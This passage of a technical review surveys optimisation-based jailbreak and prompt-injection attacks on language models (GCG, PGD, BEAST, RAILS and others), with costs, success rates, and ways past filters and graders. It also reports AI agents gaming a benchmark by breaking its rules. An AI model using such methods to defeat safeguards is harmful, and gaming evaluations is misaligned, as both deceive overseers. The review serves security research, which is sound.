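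To make one suffix work on many requests, GCG sums the gradients and losses for all of them, adding a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 new ones. Surprisingly, suffixes that they optimised for one request at a time worked in only 56% of cases. Perhaps optimising on many requests keeps a suffix from depending on the quirks of one.

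### The cost of a run

For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens of text, a forward pass uses 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs, so checking 128 candidates per step uses 1.79 × 10^14. The gradient adds 2.8 × 10^12, less than 2% of the step's total of about 1.8 × 10^14. A run of 500 steps uses about 9 × 10^16 FLOPs and takes about 15 minutes on a processor that sustains 10^14 FLOPs a second. With the default 512 candidates, the same run takes about an hour.

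The compute needed also grows with the length of the text. By this count, an attack hidden in a 1,000-token email would need ten times as much. An attacker can avoid much of the extra compute by storing the model's results for everything before the suffix, since that part never changes.

### Strings that don't survive as text

GCG searches over token IDs, but most attackers have to submit text. If the search finds a suffix that contains the token *vio* followed by *lin*, the submitted text will contain "violin", which the tokenizer may well encode as the single token *violin*. The model then receives a different input from the one the attacker optimised, and the attack may stop working.

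Wallace and colleagues met this retokenization problem when they attacked GPT-2. After each replacement, they converted the trigger to text and split it into tokens again. Retokenization rarely affected the search with triggers of three to six tokens. A 20-token suffix made of unrelated fragments has many more places where neighbouring tokens can merge. A search can discard any candidate whose tokens change after conversion to text and back. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a similar step for attacks that optimise blends of tokens, in which the attacker converts the result to text and back into tokens.

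Success rates can be misleading if researchers don't check that the suffixes survive conversion to text. In *Claudini*, both the search and the final test used token numbers, and some of the suffixes may not survive that conversion. The reported results therefore apply to an attacker who can feed token numbers straight into the model, and an attacker who plants text in a web page might do worse.

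### Blending tokens during the search

Another gradient method, continuous relaxation, lets each position in the suffix hold a blend of tokens during the search. The blend is a set of weights that add up to 1, such as 70% *bow* and 30% *string*, and the model receives the corresponding average of the embeddings. Because the weights can change by small amounts, the attacker can use ordinary gradient descent and adjust every position at once. Each step needs only two or three passes through the model instead of hundreds.

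The attacker eventually has to turn each blend back into a real token, usually by picking the one with the largest weight. Early versions failed at this step. Blends give the attacker far more freedom than tokens do, as Fort's much stronger attacks on activations suggest. Gradient descent tends to use that freedom to find a mixture of very many tokens that works well but doesn't resemble any single token. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GBDA and PEZ, two earlier methods that use gradient descent in this way, didn't force even one exact string on either model.

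*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) made the approach competitive by correcting the token weights after each gradient step. The first correction subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, using whatever amount makes the weights add up to 1. For example, if a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the correction subtracts 0.2 to give 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which removes the third token from the blend. The second correction limits how evenly the weights may be spread, and might move the remaining two to 0.8 and 0.2. On one prompt for the Falcon model, the two corrections cut the options at each position from about 65,000 to about ten.

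On Vicuna, projected gradient descent (PGD) had a success rate of 87% after 60 seconds per prompt on one A100, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. PGD completed 28.2 steps a second and GCG 0.3, mostly because a GCG step with 256 candidates takes about 86 times as much compute. PGD makes far less progress per step, so its overall advantage was smaller, at most tenfold. The researchers averaged the times over 25 prompts attacked in parallel, so an attacker with one target would get that efficiency only by running many attempts on it at once.

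Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, reduce the blending gradually. Their method, ADC, limits the number of tokens in each blend to

S = e^w

where w is the number of target tokens that the model still gets wrong. With ten wrong tokens, a blend may contain about 22,000 tokens, which is hardly a restriction. With three it may contain 20, and with none it must be a single real token. When S falls between whole numbers, some positions get the higher limit and the rest the lower one. At S = 1.2, for example, four of 20 positions may blend two tokens and the other 16 must each hold one.

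ADC often gets stuck, so Hu and colleagues run it from 16 random starts in parallel for up to 5,000 steps. This uses about 93% of the compute of a default GCG run. They also combine ADC with GCG because ADC slows down once the loss is low. They report beating GCG on three models with two-thirds of the compute and half the running time.

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) use an update that doesn't need a separate projection in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*. It multiplies each weight by e^(−ηd), where d is that weight's gradient entry and η is the step size, and then divides by the total. If η = 1, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with gradient entries of 1, 0 and −1 become 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. They prove that this method converges, but only to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a working suffix. The proof doesn't cover the version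 with the Adam optimiser, which they adopted to make the search faster and more stable.

### Cheaper checks and cheaper gradients

GCG uses nearly all its compute to check candidates, so an obvious way to reduce that compute is to check them on a smaller model. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) describes how to do this without relying too heavily on the small model. The small model scores every candidate, and the target model scores a small sample, the probe set. The method measures how well the two models' scores agree on the probe set, and uses the result to decide how many of the small model's highest-ranked candidates the target model should check. It measures agreement again at every step, because agreement can vary a lot from one set of candidates to the next.

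If the target has 7 billion parameters and the small model has 0.5 billion, scoring 512 candidates on the small model takes about as much compute as scoring 37 on the target. Using the target to score a probe set of 16 and 64 of the small model's top-ranked candidates brings the total to the equivalent of about 117 target evaluations, instead of 512. In *Claudini*'s comparison at equal compute, probe sampling modestly reduced the average loss, from GCG's 4.43 to 4.10.

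*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) removes the backward pass and uses a fitted linear formula to predict the gradient from the vectors in one of the model's intermediate layers. Its headline result is a 532% increase in successful attacks per second, from 0.65 to 4.11, for a one-step attack on the embeddings of Qwen3-4B. The share of attempts that succeeded in that attack fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

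With GCG, predicted gradients made each run 1.5 to 3 times faster and roughly doubled the number of successful attacks per second, with little change in success rates. Against Qwen2.5-3B on the HarmBench test set, GCG succeeded on 49.4% of prompts with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. Against Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 17.2% and 19.4%, respectively. A poor prediction does limited harm because GCG uses the gradient only to propose candidates and then checks their real losses.

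This raises the question of how much GCG needs the gradient. Random-token suffixes succeeded on only 5.9% of prompts against Qwen2.5-3B, but the researchers didn't use a search to improve them. A better comparison, which they didn't run, would be a search that tries random token swaps and computes the actual loss for each.

The speed-up is unlikely to carry over to GCG's default settings. With 512 candidates, the gradient takes only about 0.4% of the compute in a step, so removing it should save very little time. The reported gain suggests that the tests used far fewer candidates, or that backward passes are much slower in practice than their FLOP count implies. The formula must also be trained for each new model and type of prompt. In one embedding attack, training took about 160 to 260 seconds, and the method saved that much time only after 1,280 to 2,113 prompts. Gradient prediction is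 therefore more useful to a laboratory that tests thousands of prompts than to an attacker with one target.

### Thirty-three methods on one task

Most of these speed-ups were reported by the people who invented the methods, and each team chose its own models, targets and settings. *Claudini* compares 33 methods on the same task, forcing ten random tokens with a 15-token suffix, and allows each method 10^17 FLOPs. The table shows the average loss on new targets for some of these methods. I-GCG is an improved version of GCG, and "tuned" means that Optuna, a standard tool for adjusting settings automatically, was run for 100 trials to find better settings.

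| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 6.66 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 9.24 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| Probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 2.96 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 4.10 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
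| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| Best method written by Claude | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

Although the paper defines the loss as a total, these figures must be averages per token. A model that gave equal probability to each of Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.9 per token, or 119 for the whole target, and the weakest methods had losses between 10 and 20. GCG's average of 4.43 therefore means a typical probability of about 1% for each target token. Most published methods did not come close to forcing the target within this budget.

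PGD and ADC did no better than GCG on average, although they are reported to be faster. The test may be unfair to them, since the researchers removed features designed for jailbreaks, such as the extra weight that PGD gives to the first target token. Still, tuning GCG's settings improved results more than switching to PGD, ADC or probe sampling. When a new method beats GCG's default settings, much of the improvement may therefore come from better settings. The averages can also mislead, because ADC was the best method in the whole comparison on Gemma-2-2B and one of the weaker ones on Qwen.

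### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* then gave AI agents the code and results for all 33 methods and asked for better ones. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm and tested it on five random targets. Over 100 experiments, the researchers moved the agent from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B whenever progress stalled.

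On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best tuned baseline had a loss of 1.70 on the practice targets, and the agent's 82nd version had a loss of 0.12. On new targets, the baseline's loss was 2.47 and the agent's was 0.27, which correspond to typical probabilities of 8% and 76% per target token.

Version 82 does not lead on every model. On Llama-2-7B, its loss was 4.49, worse than tuned GCG's 3.05 and also worse than GCG with default settings. On Gemma-2-2B, it did worse than ordinary ADC. It did well on Llama-3-8B, which was not used to develop it.

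The researchers also tried the new methods on a practical task, the "Hacked" prompt injection, against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist instructions in untrusted text. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the method written by Claude reached 84% and one by another model, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%. The agents had developed these methods on random tokens and other models, so the results are good evidence that they found better ways to search, not just tricks for one target.

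In the published examples, the suffix follows a plain request to ignore earlier instructions and print the word. Several of the suffixes also contain readable fragments that repeat the request or the word. The attacks therefore combine persuasion in ordinary language with optimised gibberish, and the 100% figure doesn't show how much each part contributed. In a separate experiment, agents wrote methods that got past an open-weight safety classifier more often than any of the published methods.

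#### Overfitting and shortcuts

Automatic tuning can overfit, improving a method on the practice targets but not on new ones. Optuna's practice loss kept falling after its loss on new targets had stopped improving. The best method by GLM-5.1, another agent, had a loss of 1.89 on the practice targets and 3.64 on new ones. Claude's loss also roughly doubled on new targets, but it had been so low on the practice targets that Claude kept its lead.

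Agents can also improve a score without improving the attack. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 was starting its search from a suffix that already contained the target, which was possible because the suffix had 15 tokens and the target had ten. Because language models are good at repeating text, this gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any real search achieved. The researchers told it to stop and left this version out of the main comparison. On prompt injection, the copying version did worse than the best tuned baseline.

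In another run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and began to game the test. It used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and reused suffixes from earlier runs. The practice loss fell sharply, but the results on new targets didn't improve.

#### Few new ideas

The winning method, version 82, mostly recombines existing techniques. It adds to ADC a technique from I-GCG that weakens the gradient passing through each layer's normalisation step, so that more of the signal comes through the direct connections between layers. The agent then tried dozens of settings. Kimi K2.6 independently found the same combination. The few original ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving, such as changing some tokens at random after a long time without progress.

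The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier work. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its lowest practice loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library. It found probe sampling online and downloaded a small Qwen model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and finished at 6.03, compared with 1.06 with the library. The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged originality, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea. Whether an attack is original may not matter much to a defender, since combining known methods was enough to beat every one of those methods on average.

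### Eight input tokens per output token?

Fort estimates that an attack needs eight suffix tokens for each target token, or about 80 for a ten-token target. On Qwen-2.5-7B, 15 were enough to meet Fort's standard, which is that the model ranks half of the target tokens first. A token that isn't ranked first has a probability of at most one half, and so a loss of at least 0.69. The average loss was 0.27, so at most 39% of the target tokens were not ranked first. The ratio for this model is therefore 1.5 or lower.

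The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Fort used Pythia-70m, which is about 100 times smaller than the model in *Claudini* and wasn't trained to follow instructions. Fort's attacker controlled the start of a random 40-token text, so unrelated tokens often stood between the attack and the target. In *Claudini*, the suffix was the only input apart from the chat formatting, and the search had about 30 times as much compute. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

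Copying suggests that the ratio can get close to one. A model that follows instructions reliably can repeat a sequence on request, so the input needs only the sequence and a few tokens for the request. Those extra tokens matter less as the target gets longer. A ratio close to one is near the limit set by counting the possible inputs. However, copying doesn't help much if the attacker has to keep the target text out of the input, and a small model given random tokens is unlikely to copy them.

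Ordinary sentences are easier to force than random tokens. Zou and colleagues used 20-token prompts to force sentences that averaged 16 tokens, but much of each sentence was predictable from its beginning, so those results are weak evidence for or against Fort's estimate.

The figure of eight is best read as a measurement of one small model under one fairly weak search. Even with a stronger search, results vary widely between models. With the same suffix length and budget that worked so well on Qwen, the best loss in the table for Llama-2-7B is 3.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 5% per target token. Fort's more general claim, that the length of the target grows in proportion to the length of the input, could still be right, but the random-token experiments in *Claudini* can't test it because they used only one suffix length and one target length.

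## Experiments without gradients

GCG uses the gradient only to decide which candidate strings to try. An attacker who instead swaps tokens at random needs only the probabilities the model assigns to the target, so the same kind of search can work on a hosted model whose weights are secret.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compares a bare random search with GCG on Llama-2-7B to measure how much the gradient helps. With 20-token suffixes and 250,000 evaluations each, the random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

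*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) improved on purely random swaps. Its search tries one replacement at every position, finds the position where the loss falls most, and searches there for the rest of the step. In forcing exact strings from Vicuna 7B, it beat GCG by about 30% without the gradient. With the gradient, it needed half as many queries as GCG. The gradient therefore helps, but choosing better positions for swaps can compensate for losing it.

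### Growing a suffix one token at a time

BEAST, an early gradient-free attack built for speed, starts with no suffix at all and adds tokens to the end. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*. It keeps a beam of k candidate suffixes and works as follows:

1. The model reads the request, and BEAST samples k first tokens from the model's own next-token probabilities.
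2. For each suffix in the beam, it samples k possible next tokens, which gives k² longer candidates.
3. It computes the target's loss for every candidate and keeps the k candidates with the lowest loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the suffixes have 40 tokens, then returns the best suffix it has found.

Suppose the target is *violin*, k is 2, and the beam holds *bow* and *old*. The next step might look like this (the losses are invented).

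| Candidate | Loss for *violin* | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| *bow and* | 1.5 | yes |
| *bow tie* | 2.3 | no |
| *old wooden* | 1.7 | yes |
| *old man* | 2.6 | no |

Keeping two candidates means *old wooden* can still overtake *bow and* later. Each token is a plausible continuation, so the suffixes look more like ordinary text than GCG's do. But BEAST can't revise an earlier token, and it rarely tries tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

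Sadasivan and colleagues report that BEAST is 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. It mostly saves time by checking fewer candidates. With k = 15, it checks about 8,800 in a full run, compared with 256,000 for GCG's default settings. Sadasivan and colleagues credit the absence of gradients, but that can't be the main reason, because computing the gradient takes so little of GCG's compute.

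The table gives success rates on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card.

| Model | No attack | One minute | Two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 87% |
| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 12% |

The results for Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia are weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness, since those models complied almost every time without it. The most impressive result was on Vicuna, where the attack reached a 66% success rate with only ten seconds per prompt and k = 3. The attack mostly failed on Llama-2, which had more careful safety training.

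The researchers generated five replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply lacked a stock refusal phrase. Human raters broadly agreed with this measure on Vicuna. Yet Nurlanov and colleagues list BEAST's success rate as only 12% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2, based on a classifier that checks the full reply for harmful content. They took those figures from earlier comparisons, so the requests and settings may also differ.

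BEAST can also make a model less accurate without targeting a particular output. When Sadasivan and colleagues searched for suffixes that made Vicuna's replies less predictable, the model's share of wrong answers to a set of tricky factual questions rose from 37% to 52%.

### Where the search starts

The starting point can matter more than the search. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, placed each request in a long hand-written template and added a 25-token suffix. They then ran a random search of up to 10,000 steps. Each step changes a few neighbouring tokens and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more likely as the first word of the reply. They also tried starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, which they call self-transfer.

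| Model | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |

On Llama-2, starting from a better suffix added as much to the attack's success as the search did. The count of 10,000 steps excludes the work of finding that suffix and of tuning the template by hand on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

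Hayase and colleagues tried a harder task, making OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct output exact strings. At each step, their attack makes 8,192 single-token changes to the best attack string so far. It scores all of them with a local copy of Mistral 7B and sends only the 32 most promising to OpenAI's model. The attack produced 80% of 574 target strings for at most ten cents each in fees, and 86% for at most twenty.

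Much of this success came from copying. The search began with a 20-token prompt filled with repetitions of the target, and for 28% of the targets this prompt worked without any search. Starting from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only two of the 20 targets tried. Copying also explains why the target's length mattered. The attack forced 98% of the targets that fit inside the prompt, but far fewer of the longer ones. Doubling the prompt to 40 tokens solved all 39 of the long targets that had failed, at an average cost of 41 cents.

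The fees also don't cover local computation. With a 20-token prompt and a 20-token target, scoring 8,192 candidates on Mistral takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOPs, so twenty steps would use up the smaller compute budget in *Claudini*.

### When a service hides its probabilities

OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the five likeliest tokens, and a target token is seldom among them at first. It also let users add a bias to any token's logit. Hayase and colleagues used the bias to lift the target token into the top five, then worked out its true probability from the distorted one:

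p_true = p_biased / (e^bias (1 − p_biased) + p_biased)

If a bias of 3 gives *violin* a probability of 0.67, its probability without the bias is 0.09, as in the first example in the opening section. The interface accepted only one bias per reply, so each token of the target needed a separate query. In March 2024 OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the returned list. A slower method still worked two months later, but it cost much more.

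The probabilities a model returns can also be noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with all randomness supposedly switched off, and the probabilities still varied. When Hayase and colleagues retested their successful prompts, about 90% produced the target again.

Any numerical score can guide a search. OpenAI's moderation service returned scores for categories of harmful text, and Hayase and colleagues searched for a suffix that lowered those scores. After 2,000 requests, they found a 20-token suffix that got 99% of new test strings past the filter, compared with about 34% without a suffix.

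If a service returns only text, the attacker can estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of *violin* from 9% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the attacker needs about 1,600 replies to each version of the prompt, compared with one query per version if the service returned probabilities.

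Anthropic didn't provide probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run their search on them. Suffixes found on GPT-4 worked for every request against Claude 3 Sonnet but for none against Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's interface also let users write the opening of the model's reply. The researchers combined this feature with their template and jailbroke every Claude model they tested without any search.

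### From a low loss to a successful attack

A search can reach a low loss and still fail, because the model may write the target opening and then refuse. Nurlanov and colleagues address this in their full method, RAILS, with two additions to the bare random search.

The first is a stricter loss. Once the model's greedy output departs from the target, every later target token gets a fixed penalty of 100, however probable it is. If the third of ten tokens is wrong, the last seven all get the penalty, which pushes the search to fix the third token first. Removing the penalty lowered success on Llama-2 only from 80% to 77%.

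The second addition matters far more. RAILS records every string it tries and picks 100 at the end. Half have the lowest losses, and half come from randomly chosen stages of the search, because the lowest-loss strings tend to be near-copies of one another. RAILS then generates a reply to each and uses a classifier to select the prompts that worked. With a single final attempt, this succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the bare search.

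Generating 100 replies of 512 tokens and checking them with a classifier of similar size would add less than 1% to the search's compute. An attacker who can read the model's replies therefore gains much more from checking them than from adding gradients.

### Strings with no request in them

All these attacks keep some meaningful text, such as a request or a copy of the target. Rando and Vaiter (2026) removed this text in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*. Their search starts with 100 exclamation marks as the whole user message and looks for a string that makes the model write the opening of a harmful reply. It goes through the positions in order, tries five random tokens at each, and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. A second model judges the replies produced during the search, and an attack succeeds if any reply gets full marks for both harmfulness and relevance.

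With up to 100,000 evaluations per target, the search succeeded on 90% of 50 targets for Mistral 7B, 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 62% for Llama-2-7B and 52% for Gemma 7B. Successful runs took about 18,000 evaluations on average for Mistral and 49,000 for Gemma, but the number varied greatly between targets. Rando and Vaiter conclude that the task is harder than finding a suffix for an existing request, but they didn't run suffix attacks under the same conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Their conclusion fits with how much the template helped Andriushchenko and colleagues.

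They call the strings "natural backdoors" that arose in training. Their evidence is that the models assign the strings extremely low probability, but that is true of almost any sequence of random tokens. A simpler explanation is that an attacker who can choose 100 tokens has an enormous number of possible inputs. As in *Claudini*, the search also feeds token numbers directly to the model, so some strings may not work when entered as text.

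### The cost of searching

The number of evaluations determines most of the cost. The estimates below assume a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens per evaluation.

| Search | Evaluations | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, k = 3 | 350 | 5 × 10^14 |
| BEAST, k = 15 | 8,800 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| Random search with a template, full run | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^16 |
| RAILS on Vicuna, average to first success | 12,000 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
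| Junking, average successful run | 18,000 to 49,000 | 2.6 to 6.9 × 10^16 |
| RAILS on Llama-2, average to first success | 177,000 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| GCG, default full run | 256,000 | 3.6 × 10^17 |

The figure for random search is too low because the template makes the input several times longer. The searches also had different goals and judges, so the table can't be used to rank them. The fairest comparison is between the two RAILS rows, where the choice of model alone can change the figure 14-fold.

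### Rare tokens and unusual splits

Attackers can find some inputs that disrupt a model with little or no search, such as tokens that rarely appeared in its training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes from different text. A string that is common in the vocabulary text but rare in the training text still gets its own token. That token's embedding stays close to its random starting value, and later layers are barely trained to process it.

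Such "glitch" tokens can produce strange errors. When OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003 was prompted to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "Distribute". Its answer to a question about "TheNitrome" began by describing curry, but with a space after "The", the answer correctly identified a game studio. Finding these tokens takes little compute. Testing whether a 7-billion-parameter model can repeat each of 50,257 tokens, at 30 tokens per test, would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, and the results could be reused in every later attack on that model. But the attacker has little control over the error, so glitch tokens are better for disrupting a prediction than for forcing a chosen one.

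A model can also be given familiar text split into unfamiliar tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into *p* and *enguin*, but its vocabulary also contains *peng* and *uin*, which spell the same word. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that models still understand such splits. On 15 multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three models fell gradually as the splits moved further from the standard one.

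Safety training uses the standard way of splitting text into tokens, so it may not fully carry over to other splits. Geh and colleagues searched for a split that makes an agreeing reply more likely, changing a few token boundaries at a time and leaving the text unchanged. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it answered a harmful request. On Zou and colleagues' requests, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 for GCG. Gemma 2's reached 0.15, slightly below GCG's 0.17.

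The attack works only if the attacker can send token IDs directly. A service that accepts text will tokenize it in the standard way, which undoes the change. Someone running an open-weight model can use the attack, but they can also use gradients or edit the weights.

### Capital letters and worked examples

Plain text preserves capital letters, and they change the tokens. Writers often use them for emphasis, so a model could plausibly learn to treat them as a sign of importance. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the part of a text that contained the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case. This increased attention to the capitalised words in all seven language models without a separate reasoning phase. Reasoning reduced the effect in text.

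More attention didn't reliably improve accuracy, which rose in some cases and fell in others. Alternating capitals and small letters could lower it. The researchers also used the benchmark's answer labels to decide what to capitalise. The results show that capitals affect the model's internal processing, but are weak evidence that an attacker could use capitals to choose the output.

Worked examples have a more direct effect. Users often show a model a few inputs with the correct outputs, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the model infers the task from them. An attacker who changes these examples can affect the answers to later questions without changing the questions. The effect can be large even without a search. Andriushchenko and colleagues' usual template succeeded on 8% of requests to R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. A different prompt, which included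 an example of the unwanted behaviour, succeeded on 90%.

Subtler versions leave the labels correct and change only a few words in the inputs. *BAM-ICL*, by Chu, Zhao and colleagues, first works out which examples influence the answer most and allows larger changes to those. If three examples have relative weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first gets 60% of the permitted change. The method then alters each example in turn, without seeing the ones that follow. The paper describes an attacker with no access to the model's internals, but both stages use gradients, so such an attacker would need to prepare the changes on another model.

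### Fooling a model that grades answers

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers. The grader reads a question, a reference answer and a response, then replies yes or no, so an attack only has to change that one word. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered from a failed training run that this can be easy, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only short introductory phrases, which its grader kept marking as correct.

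They then tested ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock phrases that announce a solution. The table shows how often graders accepted them on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Grader | Average of ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
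| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Anyone who knows these responses can use them without a search, and a model in training can find them by trial and error. Removing the question from the grader's prompt greatly reduced the problem. One possible explanation is that a grader given the question solves it and compares its own answer, instead of the empty response, with the reference. Asking graders to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help.

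Training did help. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Graders trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten responses, and the smaller grader still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on LLM graders, describes work in which emojis disrupted the way a safety grader's tokenizer split the text. The emojis' meaning also affected the verdict, with cheerful ones pushing it towards "harmless" and negative ones towards "harmful".

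Grading errors also make reported attack success rates less reliable, especially when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 20 failures 18% of the time, and at least one of 100 failures 63% of the time. RAILS makes up to 20 final attempts, and Rando and Vaiter count the best reply from a whole search. Their judges' error rates could be much lower than 1%, and errors on similar replies are unlikely to be independent. But Andriushchenko and colleagues report a 100% success rate against Claude 2.1, and when they read the replies, they found that their judge, GPT-4, had counted several failures as successes.

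## Studies of model internals: why a few tokens outweigh the rest

The searches described so far use only changes in the loss, so they require no understanding of how the model works. They also don't explain why 20 tokens of gibberish can outweigh a clear request. To find out, researchers trace a prediction back through the model to the parts of the input that produced it.

### Tracing a prediction to the input

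Each token has a vector, called its residual stream, that every layer adds to. In a layer's attention step, several heads work in parallel, each weighting earlier tokens in its own way. The logits depend on the final sum at the last position, so researchers can split that sum into the contributions of single layers, heads or input tokens. Direct logit attribution converts each contribution into its effect on the logits. If one head adds 1.2 to the logit of *violin* and subtracts 0.3 from that of *mat*, it accounts for 1.5 of the gap between them.

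Attention weights are easier to read. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) describes a head that attended mainly to the word "exploit" in a request when an attack failed, but mainly to a token in the suffix when the suffix worked. But a high weight only means that the head read a lot from that position. The vector it read may be short or have little effect on the prediction.

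Interventions give stronger evidence. In attention knockout, researchers set the attention between two groups of tokens to zero and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy vectors from one run of the model into another. Both methods need controls, because any large disturbance can change the output. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced Qwen2.5-1.5B to start its replies with agreement, then replaced the vector at the start of the reply with an average vector from harmful requests. The model went back to refusing every time. But an average vector from harmless requests had the same effect, so the first result was not evidence that information about harm had restored the refusals.

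### How a suffix captures the last tokens before the reply

A chat model's input ends with a few fixed template tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) report in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that GCG suffixes work mainly through these tokens. They collected 1,200 suffixes from GCG runs on Gemma2-2B, each run aimed at a single request, and measured each suffix's universality, the share of 741 requests on which it worked. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

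When the researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, almost every attack failed. Stopping the reply from attending to the suffix had that effect only occasionally. The suffix also does more than produce an agreeing first word. When the researchers wrote an agreeing opening into the reply, stopping the template tokens from attending to the suffix still blocked over 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

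They then paired failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made the failed attack succeed in most of the 300 pairs.

To measure how strongly a suffix affects the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score. In each layer, the attention step adds a vector Y to that token, and Y is the sum of what all the tokens it attends to contribute. If a group of tokens contributes c in total, its score is

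D = (c · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The groups' scores add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (−1, 1) and the template (1, 0). Then Y is (3, 2), and the scores are 0.85, −0.08 and 0.23. The suffix accounts for most of the result, and the request reduces it slightly.

In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's score fell sharply. More universal suffixes also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma2-2B and 0.62 in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. These correlations still leave much of the variation in universality unexplained.

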